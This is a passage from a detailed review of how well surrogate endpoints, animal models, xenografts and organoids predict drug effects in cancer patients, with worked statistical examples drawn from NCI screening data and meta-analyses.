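The last condition, which is the hardest to meet, is λ(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ(*t* | *S*) in Prentice's notation, where λ is the rate at which patients die at time *t*, *S* is the surrogate and *Z* is the treatment. Knowing which treatment a patient received should not change a survival forecast that already uses the patient's surrogate measurements. The heart drugs failed this condition badly because they affected survival through something other than the extra beats.

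A surrogate can pass for the wrong reasons. A small trial may find no significant treatment effect after adjusting for the surrogate just because it is small. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also explains a subtler problem. Randomisation balances the treatment groups, but not the groups of patients with high and low surrogate values. If an unmeasured factor such as general frailty affects both the surrogate and survival, adjusting for the surrogate brings this imbalance into the comparison. In the worst case, called the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment shortens lives even though it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with longer survival.

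Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a definition that avoids adjusting for the surrogate in this way. As Weir and Taylor explain, researchers imagine each patient under both treatments and pick out those whose surrogate would be the same either way. If the surrogate is valid, the treatment should not affect survival in this group. The idea is sound, but nobody can observe directly who belongs to the group, because each patient gets only one of the treatments.

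#### Comparing effects across trials

Most researchers who validate cancer surrogates now compare many trials. Each trial provides one pair of numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival. The usual measure is the *hazard ratio*, the rate of deaths (or of progression) in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 0.8 means the rate is 20% lower in the treated group. Researchers plot the logarithms of the two ratios against each other, fit a straight line and calculate *R*², the square of the correlation. An *R*² of 1 would mean the effect on the surrogate predicted the effect on survival perfectly. This is very close to predictive validity as Scannell and colleagues define it, because each point represents a treatment, not a patient.

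There is no natural cut-off for how strong the correlation must be. According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care considers a surrogate highly reliable if the whole 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at or above 0.85 (an *R*² of 0.72), and invalid if the whole interval is at or below 0.70 (an *R*² of 0.49). It considers any other result uncertain. Researchers can also calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which they could confidently predict some improvement in survival.

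### How well surrogates predict survival in cancer

Few cancer surrogates come close to the German standard. Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed earlier trial-level analyses, most of which had reported little correlation with survival, according to Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015). A later, larger review by Haslam and colleagues also found mostly low or modest correlations.

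Recent results vary with the cancer and the surrogate. Across 32 trials in advanced liver cancer, *Surrogacy of one-year survival for overall survival in advanced hepatocellular carcinoma* found an *R*² of 0.58 between treatment effects on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and effects on overall survival. Mohr and co-authors (2025) found a moderate correlation in advanced melanoma, and their equations accurately predicted survival effects in data not used to fit the equations. In rectal cancer, however, Targeted Oncology's *Rethinking Rectal Cancer End Points* (2025) reports a meta-analysis of 25 trials with nearly 12,000 patients. Treatments that more often left no living cancer in the tissue surgeons removed did not reliably extend survival more. One possible reason is that a drug can clear the visible tumour without killing tiny deposits that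 have already spread.

A surrogate may also work for one type of a cancer but not another. In *Surrogate End Points for Overall Survival in Neoadjuvant Randomized Clinical Trials*, Conforti and Loibl (2025) pooled 11 trials of treatment before surgery for early breast cancer, with 12,247 patients. They concluded that the time patients live without invasive disease is an acceptable surrogate if follow-up is long enough, except in cancers that grow in response to hormones. *Distant disease-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (Conforti, 2025) reports the same weakness for the time until cancer appears in distant organs. Hormone-sensitive cancers often return late, and patients may live for years afterwards with further treatment, so there is more time for survival to diverge from the surrogate.

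The number of patients in these analyses can give a false impression of precision, because each comparison of treatments provides only one data point. *Correlation between surrogate endpoints and overall survival in unresectable hepatocellular carcinoma patients* included 4,135 patients on immunotherapy trials, but only nine comparisons. Its *R*² for progression-free survival was 0.35, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.97, which covers almost the whole possible range. The *R*² for complete disappearance of the tumour was 0.91, but this was based on seven comparisons and was the best result among several surrogates, so the winner's curse probably explains part of the high value.

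New data often weaken a promising result. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (2026) studied the time until a patient's cancer progresses a second time, after the next treatment. Across 15 breast cancer trials, treatment effects on PFS2 correlated 0.71 with effects on overall survival (95% interval 0.20 to 0.89). A regulator would have to use early PFS2 results to predict survival in long-term follow-up. Only nine trials had the data to test this, and their correlation was 0.55, with an interval that included zero.

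Some of the agreement is also automatic, because many surrogates count deaths. In prostate cancer, for example, doctors use rising levels of a protein in the blood as an early sign that the disease has returned. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy for Adenocarcinoma* found an *R*² of only 0.16 for the time until this sign appeared, but 0.56 when deaths from any cause also counted as events. A death then counts in both the surrogate and the outcome, so the higher figure exaggerates how much the blood test itself adds.

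Survival data may hide a drug's real benefit, because patients in the comparison group often receive the new drug, or another effective one, after their cancer progresses. This may make a good surrogate look like a poor predictor of survival. Trials also differ in their patients, drugs and decade, and drugs are not randomly assigned to trials. A relationship between a surrogate and survival found across twenty chemotherapy trials may not hold for the first drug that works through the immune system.

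Regulators have to decide before survival data arrive. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration grants traditional approval based on surrogates it considers validated, and faster, provisional approval based on those it considers "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogates, in which only 14% had later been shown to extend survival. Some of the other 86% may also extend survival but lack proof because nobody ran a large enough trial, so the surrogate was often the last good evidence anyone collected.

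### When there are no outcomes to compare

For many tests, researchers have no useful outcome data, for example because the test is new or the disease has no effective drugs. They then have to use what they know about how the test works to judge how well it is likely to predict outcomes.

Scannell and colleagues recommend that a group of experts with no stake in the answer make this judgement by breaking the question into smaller ones and agreeing on what a good test should look like before examining any particular test. They could practise on tests with a known record. For example, a strain of rat with inherited high blood pressure has been a good guide to blood pressure drugs, whereas mice with Alzheimer's-like protein deposits have been a bad guide to treating people whose dementia is already moderate or advanced.

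The experts should also express their opinions as numerical estimates. "I expect a correlation of 0.7, and I am 90% sure that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8" is better than a rating of four out of five, because others can question it and later results can prove it wrong. Scannell and colleagues advise against adding the answers into a single score. They estimate that a statistical formula for combining only three ratings per test would need about 70 tests whose true quality is already known.

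Such care is unusual. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 brochures that companies prepared for doctors running first trials in people. Fewer than a third included any justification for the choice of animal model, and none compared the model with alternatives.

#### The Framework to Identify Models of Disease

A checklist for animal models comes from Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2019), in *A standardised framework to identify optimal animal models for efficacy assessment*. They screened 587 publications, selected 78 that described how researchers had validated an animal model, and grouped the criteria into eight domains:

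- **Epidemiology:** whether the disease affects the relevant sexes and ages.
- **Symptoms and natural history:** whether it begins, develops and feels the same.
- **Genetics:** whether the animal has the relevant genes and faults.
- **Biochemistry:** whether chemical markers of the disease behave as they do in people.
- **Aetiology:** whether the disease has the same cause.
- **Histology:** whether the affected tissue looks the same.
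- **Pharmacology:** whether drugs that work in people work in the animal, and drugs that fail in people fail in it.
- **Endpoints:** whether researchers measure the same things as in a clinical trial.

Each domain is worth 12.5 points out of 100. Ferreira and colleagues tried the framework on two models of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. The commonly used mouse scored 67.8 and a golden retriever with a similar disease scored 65.4, although the dog was much closer to patients in symptoms, disease course and muscle appearance. The mouse did better on pharmacology and endpoints, mainly because there were 32 published drug studies in the mouse and three in the dog. They conclude that the dog is probably the better choice for testing drugs meant to slow muscle loss, despite its lower total.

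They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the score. The two questions that compare drug effects in animals and people together carry only about 8 of the 100 points, and the rest mostly measure resemblance. The hepatitis C cell cultures were useful for reasons other than resemblance, so equal weights are hard to defend. To find better weights, researchers would have to score many models and compare the scores with how well each model had predicted results in people, but the checklist was needed because those data are missing. The framework is still useful for identifying exactly where a model and a disease differ, and for focusing experts' disagreements on specific points.

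#### Stating where a test applies

The experts can at least write down the test's domain of validity. Scannell and colleagues argue that this could have prevented many failed trials of early cancer drugs. From the 1950s, researchers screened compounds on fast-growing cancer cells in short experiments. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, but some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The screens found drugs that cured childhood leukaemias but did little for most people with slow-growing tumours. Researchers had known since the 1960s that growth rate affects how a cancer responds to these drugs, so they could have predicted this limit.

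The domain may change during one patient's illness. Imatinib usually works well against chronic myeloid leukaemia while one genetic fault drives the disease, but stops working once the cancer becomes genetically varied. A laboratory model with that single fault is therefore a good guide to the early disease but a poor guide to the late disease.

### Carrying a result to a new setting

People often apply a result outside its domain because they have no better evidence. For example, the patients in the heart trial had all recently had heart attacks, but doctors later avoided flecainide in many other kinds of heart disease. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they often had no direct evidence for doing so.

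The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a method, which they call *transportability*, for deciding when such a step is justified. It starts with a diagram of causes. For a drug trial, the diagram might have three circles that represent the drug, scarring of the heart, and death. Arrows run from the drug and from scarring to death, because both affect the risk of death. No arrow runs from scarring to the drug, because the trial assigned the drug at random. A square represents a difference between the trial's patients and the new patients. Its only arrow runs to scarring, which means that scarring is more common in one group and that nothing else relevant differs.

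If this diagram is right, researchers can reuse the trial's results for patients with and without scars and only change how many there are of each:

*P*\*(death | do(drug)) = Σ *P*(death | do(drug), *z*) × *P*\*(*z*)

The sum runs over the two values of *z*, scarred and unscarred. Asterisks mark the new population, and "do" means giving the drug to everyone rather than observing who takes it.

In an invented example, 10% of scarred patients die with the drug and 5% without it, while 1% of unscarred patients die with the drug and 2% without it. If 80% of the trial's patients have scars, 8.2% die on the drug and 4.4% on placebo, so the drug is clearly harmful. If only 10% of the new patients have scars, the formula predicts that 1.9% will die with the drug and 2.3% without it. The researchers would then know, without a new trial, that the drug is slightly helpful for the new patients.

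The diagram could also have an arrow from the square to death, perhaps because the new patients take another medicine that makes the drug more dangerous. The trial's results for scarred and unscarred patients would then not apply to the new patients, even after reweighting, and the researchers would need new data on how the drug affects them.

Mouse experiments usually have this problem. With Rova-T, mice and patients probably differed in how much of the drug they could tolerate, and no subgroup of mice tolerated it the way patients did. A small dosing study in people could supply the missing information, which a larger mouse study could not. The method also depends on researchers drawing the right diagram. If they leave out an arrow for a difference nobody has thought of, the calculation will still produce a precise answer that may be wrong.

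## Transplanted tumours: what matched records of mice and patients show

Researchers have matched old test results for dozens of candidate cancer drugs with what later happened in patients. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) began testing compounds in mice in 1955 and later sponsored trials of many of the same drugs in people. The best-known comparisons use *cell-line xenografts*, which are tumours grown in mice from human cancer cells. Laboratories keep these cells alive in dishes, often for years, so every mouse can receive nearly identical cells.

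### How the test works

Researchers first grow the cells in a nutrient liquid until they have enough for the whole experiment, and they may need hundreds of millions. *A novel engineered VEGF blocker with an excellent pharmacokinetic profile* describes a typical experiment, which tested a drug that blocks a signal tumours use to attract blood vessels. The researchers injected about 5 million colon or lung cancer cells under the skin of each mouse's flank, using 70 mice for each cancer. They used nude mice, a strain that lacks normal T cells, the immune cells that would help reject human tissue.

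The researchers waited until the tumours averaged 100 to 200 cubic millimetres, about the size of a small pea. They picked 50 mice with suitably sized tumours and randomly divided them into five groups of ten, balanced for tumour volume and body weight. Some groups received the new drug at one of two doses and others comparison treatments, mostly twice a week for four weeks. They measured the tumours and weighed the mice twice a week, because weight loss is a sign that a drug is poisoning them.

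Some tests are smaller. *Live‐cell FRET imaging‐based efficacy prediction of EGFR‐TKIs in EGFR L858R‐mutant NSCLC* describes one with five mice per group and 21 days of treatment. The researchers measured each tumour's longest and shortest diameters with callipers and calculated its volume as half the longest diameter multiplied by the square of the shortest. A tumour of 10 by 6 millimetres has a volume of 180 cubic millimetres by this formula. Overestimating the shorter diameter by half a millimetre would give 211, an error of 17%.

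Researchers turn these volumes into a score in several ways. Suppose the tumours start at 150 cubic millimetres, and untreated tumours reach 1,150 while treated ones reach 550. The untreated tumours grew by 1,000 and the treated ones by 400, so the drug inhibited growth by 60%. The NCI instead divided the final size of the treated tumours by that of the untreated ones, which gives 48% here. In its main comparison with patients, it counted a drug as active against a tumour if this ratio was 40% or less. For cancers where the researchers recorded how long the mice lived, the drug had to extend survival by at least 25%.

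The drug in this example narrowly fails. To pass, it would have to keep the treated tumours to 460 cubic millimetres, which is still three times their starting size. In a patient, a tumour that tripled would mean the treatment had failed. The NCI's criterion in people came from phase II trials, which test whether tumours respond to a drug in a fairly small group of patients. It counted a trial as positive if tumours shrank by at least half in at least 20% of patients. A drug could therefore be "active" in mice if it only slowed tumour growth, but it had to shrink tumours to meet the criterion in people.

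The NCI's ratio also depends on how fast a tumour grows without treatment. Suppose a drug halves the growth rate of any tumour. Over 24 days, an untreated tumour that doubles every four days grows 64-fold, and a treated one grows eightfold. The ratio is 12.5%, so the drug passes easily. If the untreated tumour doubles every 12 days, it grows fourfold and the treated one twofold. The ratio is 50%, so the drug fails, although it halved the growth rate in both cases.

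### From mouse leukaemias to human tumours

The NCI's first screen used three tumours that researchers transplanted from mouse to mouse, including a leukaemia called L1210. By 1968 the NCI was screening drugs only against L1210, according to Talmadge, Singh and colleagues (2007) in *Murine Models to Evaluate Novel and Conventional Therapeutic Strategies for Cancer*. Such screens mainly found drugs for fast-growing cancers, so the NCI added a mouse melanoma and a mouse lung tumour in 1972.

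In 1976 the US National Cancer Institute added human breast, colon and lung tumours to its drug screen, which researchers grew beneath the membrane around a mouse's kidney. According to Talmadge and colleagues, about 30% of the compounds that worked against at least one human tumour had not worked against the mouse tumours. Screening with L1210, a mouse leukaemia, would have missed paclitaxel (Taxol), which became a standard chemotherapy drug.

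By the late 1970s the programme was testing up to 40,000 compounds a year in mouse leukaemias, according to a history from the National Academies. It tested more than 500,000 chemicals in animals altogether, and several hundred reached clinical trials.

In 1990 the NCI replaced the leukaemia used at the start of the process with 60 lines of human cancer cells grown in dishes. The lines come from nine sources, such as brain, breast, colon and blood-forming tissue. Laboratory staff expose each line to five concentrations of a compound for 48 hours, then use a dye to measure cell growth. They record the concentration that halves growth, and promising compounds are then tested in xenografts.

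In 1995 the NCI added another step, the *hollow fibre assay*, because so many compounds looked promising in dishes. Researchers seal cancer cells inside tubes one millimetre wide, place the tubes in a mouse, treat the mouse for four days and count how many tubes show a strong effect. This predicted xenograft results fairly well. Of compounds that worked in at least ten tubes in the abdomen, 63% also worked against at least one xenograft, compared with 28% of those that worked in three or fewer. The assay could therefore save time and mice, but whether it helped find drugs for patients depended on whether xenografts did.

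### The comparison of 39 drugs

The NCI's own researchers checked this in *Relationships between drug activity in NCI preclinical in vitro and in vivo models* (Johnson, Decker and colleagues, 2001). They found 39 drugs with both xenograft results and completed phase II trials. Thirteen were standard drugs, and 26 were newer ones the NCI had put forward for human testing between 1980 and 1996. The researchers used trials with at least nine patients for the newer drugs and response rates from a cancer textbook for the standard ones. Half the drugs had results in at least 12 xenografts and at least four human cancers.

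#### Results within the same cancer type

Johnson and colleagues ranked the drugs by their effects in mice and in patients, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. Non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common kind of lung cancer, was the only cancer whose xenografts significantly predicted results in the same human cancer, with a correlation of 0.81. Breast cancer xenografts predicted results in lung cancer, melanoma and ovarian cancer, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.61, but not in breast cancer. Colon cancer xenografts predicted results in melanoma.

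The samples were too small to prove that xenografts cannot predict which cancers a drug will treat, although many people have taken this result as proof. Half of the correlations used 12 drugs or fewer. With 12 drugs, a correlation has to be about 0.7 to reach the significance level that Johnson and colleagues chose (P < 0.01), so they would usually have missed a useful correlation of 0.5.

The lung result is uncertain for the same reason. Its P value of 0.004 implies a sample of about ten drugs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.95. The researchers compared six types of xenograft with ten human cancers, and this was the highest significant correlation among up to 60, so its size is probably partly due to chance (the winner's curse).

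We would expect fewer than one of 60 results to be significant at that level by chance, but Johnson and colleagues found five. The xenografts therefore probably provided some information about the drugs. But four of the five results linked one type of cancer in mice to a different type in people, so much of this information may have been about whether a drug was generally powerful.

#### Results across all cancer types

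Johnson and colleagues then ignored cancer type and split the drugs by whether they had worked in at least a third of the xenografts tested. They compared the two groups using a strict definition of success in patients, which required a drug tested in several cancers to work in at least two of them.

| Result in xenografts | Active in patients | Inactive in patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in at least a third | 15 | 18 | 33 |
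| Active in fewer than a third | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 24 | 39 |

All 15 drugs that were active in patients had passed in mice, so the test's sensitivity was 100%. But 18 of the 24 inactive drugs had passed too, so its specificity was only 25%. A drug picked at random from the 39 had a 38% chance of being active in patients. The chance was only slightly higher, 45%, for a drug that had passed in mice, but zero for one that had failed.

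If this result is right, xenografts are useful for rejecting drugs but poor at identifying the ones that will work in patients. Rejecting the six failures would have saved the cost of their human trials without losing an active drug, but the NCI would still have had to test the other 33 in patients to find the 15 that worked.

There were only six failures. If the xenograft results had been irrelevant, all six would have been inactive in patients about 4% of the time, which is the P value of 0.04 that Johnson and colleagues report. That figure counts only results in the expected direction, and including results at least as unlikely in the other direction raises it to about 0.065. Neither value meets their threshold of 0.01.

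They also chose the one-third mark after seeing the results, because it kept the number of active drugs that failed in mice low, so the zero in the table is much less impressive. When they counted success in even one cancer as activity in patients, two of the six drugs that failed in mice were active, compared with 21 of the 33 that passed (P = 0.14). They also tried a much stricter rule for success in mice, a ratio of 10% or less, and found no useful relationship under either definition of success in patients.

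The one-third mark was also easier for some drugs to reach than others, because the number of xenografts per drug ranged from two to 45. The number of successes needed therefore ranged from one to 15.

Newell (2001) notes in *Flasks, fibres and flanks*, an editorial on the study, that the NCI had largely chosen its screening tumours because they were sensitive to drugs already known to work. The 13 standard drugs were therefore likely to do well in mice, and they may account for many of the 15 successes. A fairer test would use only the 26 newer drugs, but Johnson and colleagues do not give separate figures for them.

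Even a perfect result would have shown only that xenografts predict tumour shrinkage. The trials of surrogate endpoints showed that shrinkage is often a poor predictor of how long patients live.

Newell concluded that activity in xenografts was worth demonstrating but that mouse studies could not replace phase II trials. This seems right, because the data support a modest link between broad activity in mice and some activity in people but are too sparse to show how strong the link is.

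### A second review, by cancer type

In 2003 Voskoglou-Nomikos and colleagues published a similar review for the National Cancer Institute of Canada. They searched the literature for results on 31 *cytotoxic* drugs, which kill dividing cells. They compared the drugs' activity in human cells in dishes, human xenografts and mouse tumours in ordinary mice with response rates in phase II trials for four cancers. They also checked whether laboratory results in one cancer predicted patients' responses in that cancer, in the other three or in all four together. *Current methods in translational cancer research* summarises which tests were predictive.

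| Human cancer | Human cells in dishes | Human xenografts | Mouse tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ovarian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Breast | Yes | No | No |
| Colon | No | No | No |

The lung result matches Johnson and colleagues' finding, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. But both reviews covered cytotoxic drugs in phase II trials and probably included some of the same drugs, so they are not fully independent.

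Cells in dishes surprisingly did at least as well as xenografts, even though they are faster and cheaper to use. HogenEsch and Nikitin (2012), in *Challenges in pre-clinical testing of anti-cancer drugs in cell culture*, argue more generally that xenografts add little to cell cultures. But tests in mice can show whether a drug survives in the body long enough to reach a tumour, which tests in dishes cannot. Whether this improves predictions depends on how similar mice are to patients in this respect.

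Both reviews gave xenografts a bad reputation. The news article *From human to mouse and back* overstates their evidence. It says they showed that a drug's success in xenografts seldom carries over to patients with the same kind of cancer, except in lung and perhaps ovarian cancer. A weak correlation means the mouse results do little to separate drugs that will work from drugs that won't, but it doesn't show that most drugs that succeed in mice will fail in patients. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, 64% of the drugs that passed in mice were active in at least one human cancer.

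### Why mice and patients give different results

One common explanation is that the cells are unusual. A tumour in a patient contains many genetically different cells, whereas a cell line descends from those that happened to thrive in a dish. HogenEsch and Nikitin note that different genes are active in long-cultured cells than in tumours, and that only about 20% to 40% of cell lines will grow in nude mice. Researchers test drugs on cells selected first for growth in a dish and then for growth in a mouse, neither of which is related to how the cancer behaves in people. Talmadge and colleagues add that researchers often favour tumours that grow fast and respond readily to drugs, which makes experiments easier. This preference biases the test towards false positives.

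The missing immune system can cause errors in either direction. It prevents a fair test of drugs that work by stimulating T cells. It can also make chemotherapy look less effective than it is, because dying cancer cells release substances that alert the immune system, which helps to attack the tumour. HogenEsch and Nikitin describe experiments in which chemotherapy and radiotherapy worked less well against mouse tumours in nude mice than in normal mice. Nude mice still have some immune defences, so the same drug may give different results in different strains of immunodeficient mice.

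The tumour's location matters too. Most researchers implant tumours under the skin, where they are easy to measure, but few human cancers start there. Talmadge and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers implanted the same human colon cancer cells in three places in nude mice and treated the mice with doxorubicin, a common chemotherapy drug. The drug inhibited growth by 80% under the skin, about 40% in the bowel wall and less than 10% in the liver. Colon cancer often spreads to the liver, and a researcher who tested only tumours under the skin would have greatly overestimated how well the drug worked in the liver.

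That experiment shows that location can change the result, but not that tumours in their natural location predict patients' responses better. To show that, researchers would need to test many drugs in both locations and compare each set of results with clinical trials. Talmadge and colleagues recommend tumours in their natural location, and tumours that spread, mainly because they look more like human disease. That is a sensible reason to try them, but the hepatitis C cultures showed that resemblance is different from predictive validity.

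Mouse experiments and patient trials also differ in timing. Researchers usually treat a xenograft within days or weeks of implanting it, while it is small and has not spread. By the time patients enter a trial, their cancer may have been growing for years, and other treatments may already have failed. The mouse experiment also ends after a few weeks, often before surviving cells have time to make the tumour resistant. So the experiment can correctly show that a drug shrinks tumours without showing how soon they grow back, as happened with Rova-T.

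All these explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence for them consists of differences between mice and patients. It is much harder to show that correcting a difference improves predictions. Researchers have come closest to showing this for differences in dose.

### Matching the dose to patients

Researchers often give mice the highest dose the animals can tolerate, as doctors often do with patients on chemotherapy. But mice and people may tolerate very different amounts, and the difference varies from drug to drug.

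Mouse tests can rank drugs wrongly when mice tolerate ten times as much of one drug as people do, but only the same amount of another. Both drugs might stop tumour growth at the highest dose mice can take, but only the second could reach the same level in patients. A stricter pass mark does not fix this, because the first drug may still score higher. This may partly explain why the stricter rule did not help Johnson and colleagues.

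#### Irinotecan

Irinotecan is a chemotherapy drug that the body converts into a more potent substance called SN-38. It had shrunk many more tumours in mice than in patients, and some researchers blamed the xenografts. But *Extending Principles Learned in Model Systems to Clinical Trials Design* (1998) estimates that, at the highest doses each could tolerate, patients had only about 6% of the exposure to SN-38 that mice had. Exposure combines how much of a drug is in the blood with how long it stays there. One reason mice tolerate more is that the blood-forming cells in their bone marrow are naturally more resistant to this family of drugs.

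The researchers measured SN-38 in the blood of mice and calculated that doses of roughly 0.6 to 1.25 milligrams per kilogram a day would match the exposure in patients. One of their earlier experiments had used up to 40. At the matched exposure, two of eight colon cancer xenografts responded, which suggested a response rate of about 25% in patients. They considered this consistent with the clinical results then emerging. They also expected about half of children with neuroblastoma, a cancer of developing nerve tissue, to respond.

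Their results for a related drug, topotecan, were similar. At the exposure that adults reached in trials, it did little against colon cancer in either xenografts or people. Several childhood cancers that responded in mice also responded in patients, at rates of about 40% to 50%.

Timing also affected how well irinotecan worked in mice. The drug kills cells while they are copying their DNA, so it should kill more of them if it is present for longer. In one colon cancer xenograft, a single two-week course worked equally well at 10 or 40 milligrams per kilogram a day. Three courses at a lower dose worked much better, although the mice received only 150 milligrams per kilogram in total, compared with 400 in the single high-dose course.

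The team then tried the repeated schedule in 23 children whose cancers had returned. The average exposure to SN-38 was 104 nanogram-hours per millilitre, close to the 114 that had caused at least partial remissions in all six neuroblastoma models. Some children's tumours shrank by at least half. The trial showed that children could tolerate about the same exposure that had worked in mice.

The study did not establish that the new schedule was better for patients. The researchers acknowledged that showing this would take a randomised trial. The predicted response rates were also rough, since two responses in eight xenografts are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 65%. Clinical results for colon cancer were already coming in, so the agreement there did not test a forecast recorded in advance.

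#### The reanalysis of eight drugs

Wong, Choo and colleagues (2012) applied the same idea to eight drugs whose results in patients were already known. Some were cytotoxic and some targeted particular molecules in cancer cells. For each drug, the researchers used mouse experiments at several doses to model how tumour growth depended on the amount of drug in the body. They then replaced the mouse drug levels in the model with levels measured in people and simulated how much the drug would slow tumour growth at the doses patients received.

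The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.91 with responses in patients, compared with only 0.36 for the effects seen at the highest dose mice could tolerate. The researchers suggest that a drug is more likely to work in patients if it inhibits tumour growth by more than 60% at an exposure patients can reach.

This is the best direct evidence that the problem may lie less in xenografts themselves than in how researchers use them. With the same drugs and similar mouse data, correcting for one known difference greatly improved the forecast. But with so few drugs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.6 to 0.98 for the higher correlation and about −0.4 to 0.8 for the lower one. Wong and colleagues also knew the clinical outcomes when they did the analysis, so the method needs to be tested on drugs whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

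The correction also requires data from people. A company can estimate human drug levels before the first trial, but it can measure them only by giving the drug to patients, usually in a small phase I trial that looks for a safe dose. The correlation of 0.91 therefore describes xenografts combined with human measurements. The combination could still help a company decide whether to pay for a larger phase II trial, but it would be less useful for choosing which of a thousand compounds to give to people.

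Hanze, Lindbom and Wallin, in *Validation of Xenograft Dose Predictions for Clinical Efficacy in NSCLC*, cite earlier work on cytotoxic drugs that found a good correlation between a drug's potency in xenografts and patients' exposure to it at effective doses. But they say the link between predictions from xenografts and clinical benefit is not well studied.

#### A qualified defence

Some early results also favoured xenografts. *The response to chemotherapy of a variety of human tumour xenografts* ranked six categories of cancer by their average response in mice to the three drugs that worked best on each. The order was very similar to that of response rates in patients. Drugs that doctors already used successfully for small cell lung cancer and testicular cancer also tended to rank highly in xenografts of those cancers.

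This shows that xenografts keep some of the differences between sensitive and resistant cancers. But this is an easier task than drug discovery, because the differences between cancers are large and the drugs were already known to work.

Edward Sausville, who co-wrote the study of 39 drugs, still supported using xenografts after seeing its results. In *Contributions of human tumor xenografts to anticancer drug development*, Sausville and Burger (2006) argue that they are useful if researchers use and interpret them properly, "although not absolutely predictive" of what happens in patients. The irinotecan work supports this view, suggesting that xenografts are better for working out how much of a drug a tumour needs, and for how long, than for predicting whether the drug will work in people at doses they can tolerate.

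### Drugs that never reached patients

The matched records mostly leave out drugs that failed in mice. Of the 39 drugs that Johnson and colleagues compared with clinical results, 33 (85%) had worked in at least a third of their xenografts. Of the 256 compounds in the same paper that had been through the hollow fibre assay and been tested against at least four types of tumour, 20 (8%) did so. The drugs that reached patients had therefore done much better in mice than the compounds the NCI usually tested.

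The resulting range restriction makes correlations among the clinical drugs look too weak. The usual correction is hard to apply, since the NCI picked many of the drugs using earlier screens and included others because they were already standard treatments.

The six drugs that did badly in xenografts but still reached patients are also unlikely to be typical of drugs that fail in xenografts. They probably had something else in their favour, such as good results in mouse leukaemias or an interesting mechanism. Nobody can tell from these six how many of the thousands of drugs that researchers rejected were useful.

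Suppose researchers test 1,000 compounds in xenografts, and 80 pass. If 45% of those work in patients, as in the study of 39 drugs, the test has found 36 useful drugs. Now suppose 2% of the 920 rejected compounds would also have worked. The test has then missed about 18 useful drugs, a third of the total, and its sensitivity is 67% instead of 100%. But if researchers tried six randomly chosen rejected compounds in patients, there would be an 89% chance that none worked, the same result as in the real study.

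Paclitaxel is a rare case in which researchers could see such a mistake, because they had a second test. They would have rejected the drug based on the L1210 leukaemia results, but not based on the results in human tumours. The hollow fibre assay also missed some compounds that worked in xenografts. Johnson and colleagues found that all of these had worked only under conditions that the assay did not normally use, such as a longer gap between doses. If a xenograft test misses a good drug for the same reason, and no one tries the drug again on another schedule, the mistake never appears in the records.

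The records also cover a narrow range of drugs. Most of the 39 were cytotoxic, and Newell warned that the results might not apply to drugs designed to act on a particular fault in a cancer cell. Such drugs have since become much more common. For them, whether a xenograft has the right fault may matter more than whether it comes from the right organ, but the older comparisons did not consider the fault.

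## Patient and copy compared: tumours and organoids grown from one person

Researchers can grow a copy of a tumour from the patient's tissue, and the copy keeps most of the tumour's genetic faults. The copy may be a patient-derived xenograft, which grows in a mouse, or an organoid, a small three-dimensional culture grown in a dish. If the patient and the copy receive the same drug, researchers can see whether the copy responds as the patient does.

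### How researchers make the copies

To make a xenograft, researchers take a fragment of tumour from surgery or a biopsy and usually implant it under the skin of a mouse with a weak immune system. If it grows, they remove the new tumour, divide it and implant the pieces in more mice. Each transfer is a *passage*, and researchers may need several to get enough mice for a drug test. Green, Dam and Svendsen describe in *Mouse Avatars of Human Cancers* how Heinz-Herbert Fiebig's group in Freiburg did this in the 1980s. The group started with fragments five millimetres square and at most one millimetre thick, and tested drugs between the second and sixth passages, when the tumours grew most regularly. Laboratories now also freeze spare fragments so they can grow the same tumour again later.

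To make organoids, researchers typically put tumour cells in a supporting gel and feed them growth factors. *Patient-derived organoids as a predictive biomarker for treatment response in cancer patients* (Wensink, Elias and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 17 early studies, in which researchers exposed organoids to drugs for 2 to 24 days. Most then measured how many cells were still alive, often with a chemical that makes living cells glow. A common score is the drug concentration that halves the number of living cells. Organoids are cheaper than mice and researchers can test many drugs at once, but most organoids contain only cancer cells, so they are a poor test of drugs that act on blood vessels or the immune system.

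Comparing each patient's tumour with its own copy is a stricter test than comparing average results for each drug. If a drug shrinks 30% of tumours in mice and 30% in patients, the averages match, but the tumours that shrank in mice may have come from patients whose own tumours did not shrink. Only a comparison of pairs would reveal this. Pairing also narrows the possible reasons for a mismatch, because both tumours came from the same person. The remaining reasons are the differences between a person and a mouse or dish, the dose, and any change in either tumour since the biopsy.

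However, comparing patients with organoids grown from their own tumours tests something narrower, which is whether the organoids predict how one patient will respond to one treatment. Most of the treatments are drugs that doctors already use. A test that predicts who will respond to an established drug may still be bad at finding new ones.

### Agreement in 411 pairs

*Comparative analysis of patient-derived organoids and patient-derived xenografts as avatar models* (Romero, Magrill and colleagues, 2025) pooled 411 pairs of patient and copy from 73 publications. The copy was a xenograft in 267 pairs and an organoid in 144. Patients had received chemotherapy, targeted drugs or both, and counted as responding if their tumours shrank substantially or disappeared. The copy's response matched the patient's in 70% of pairs.

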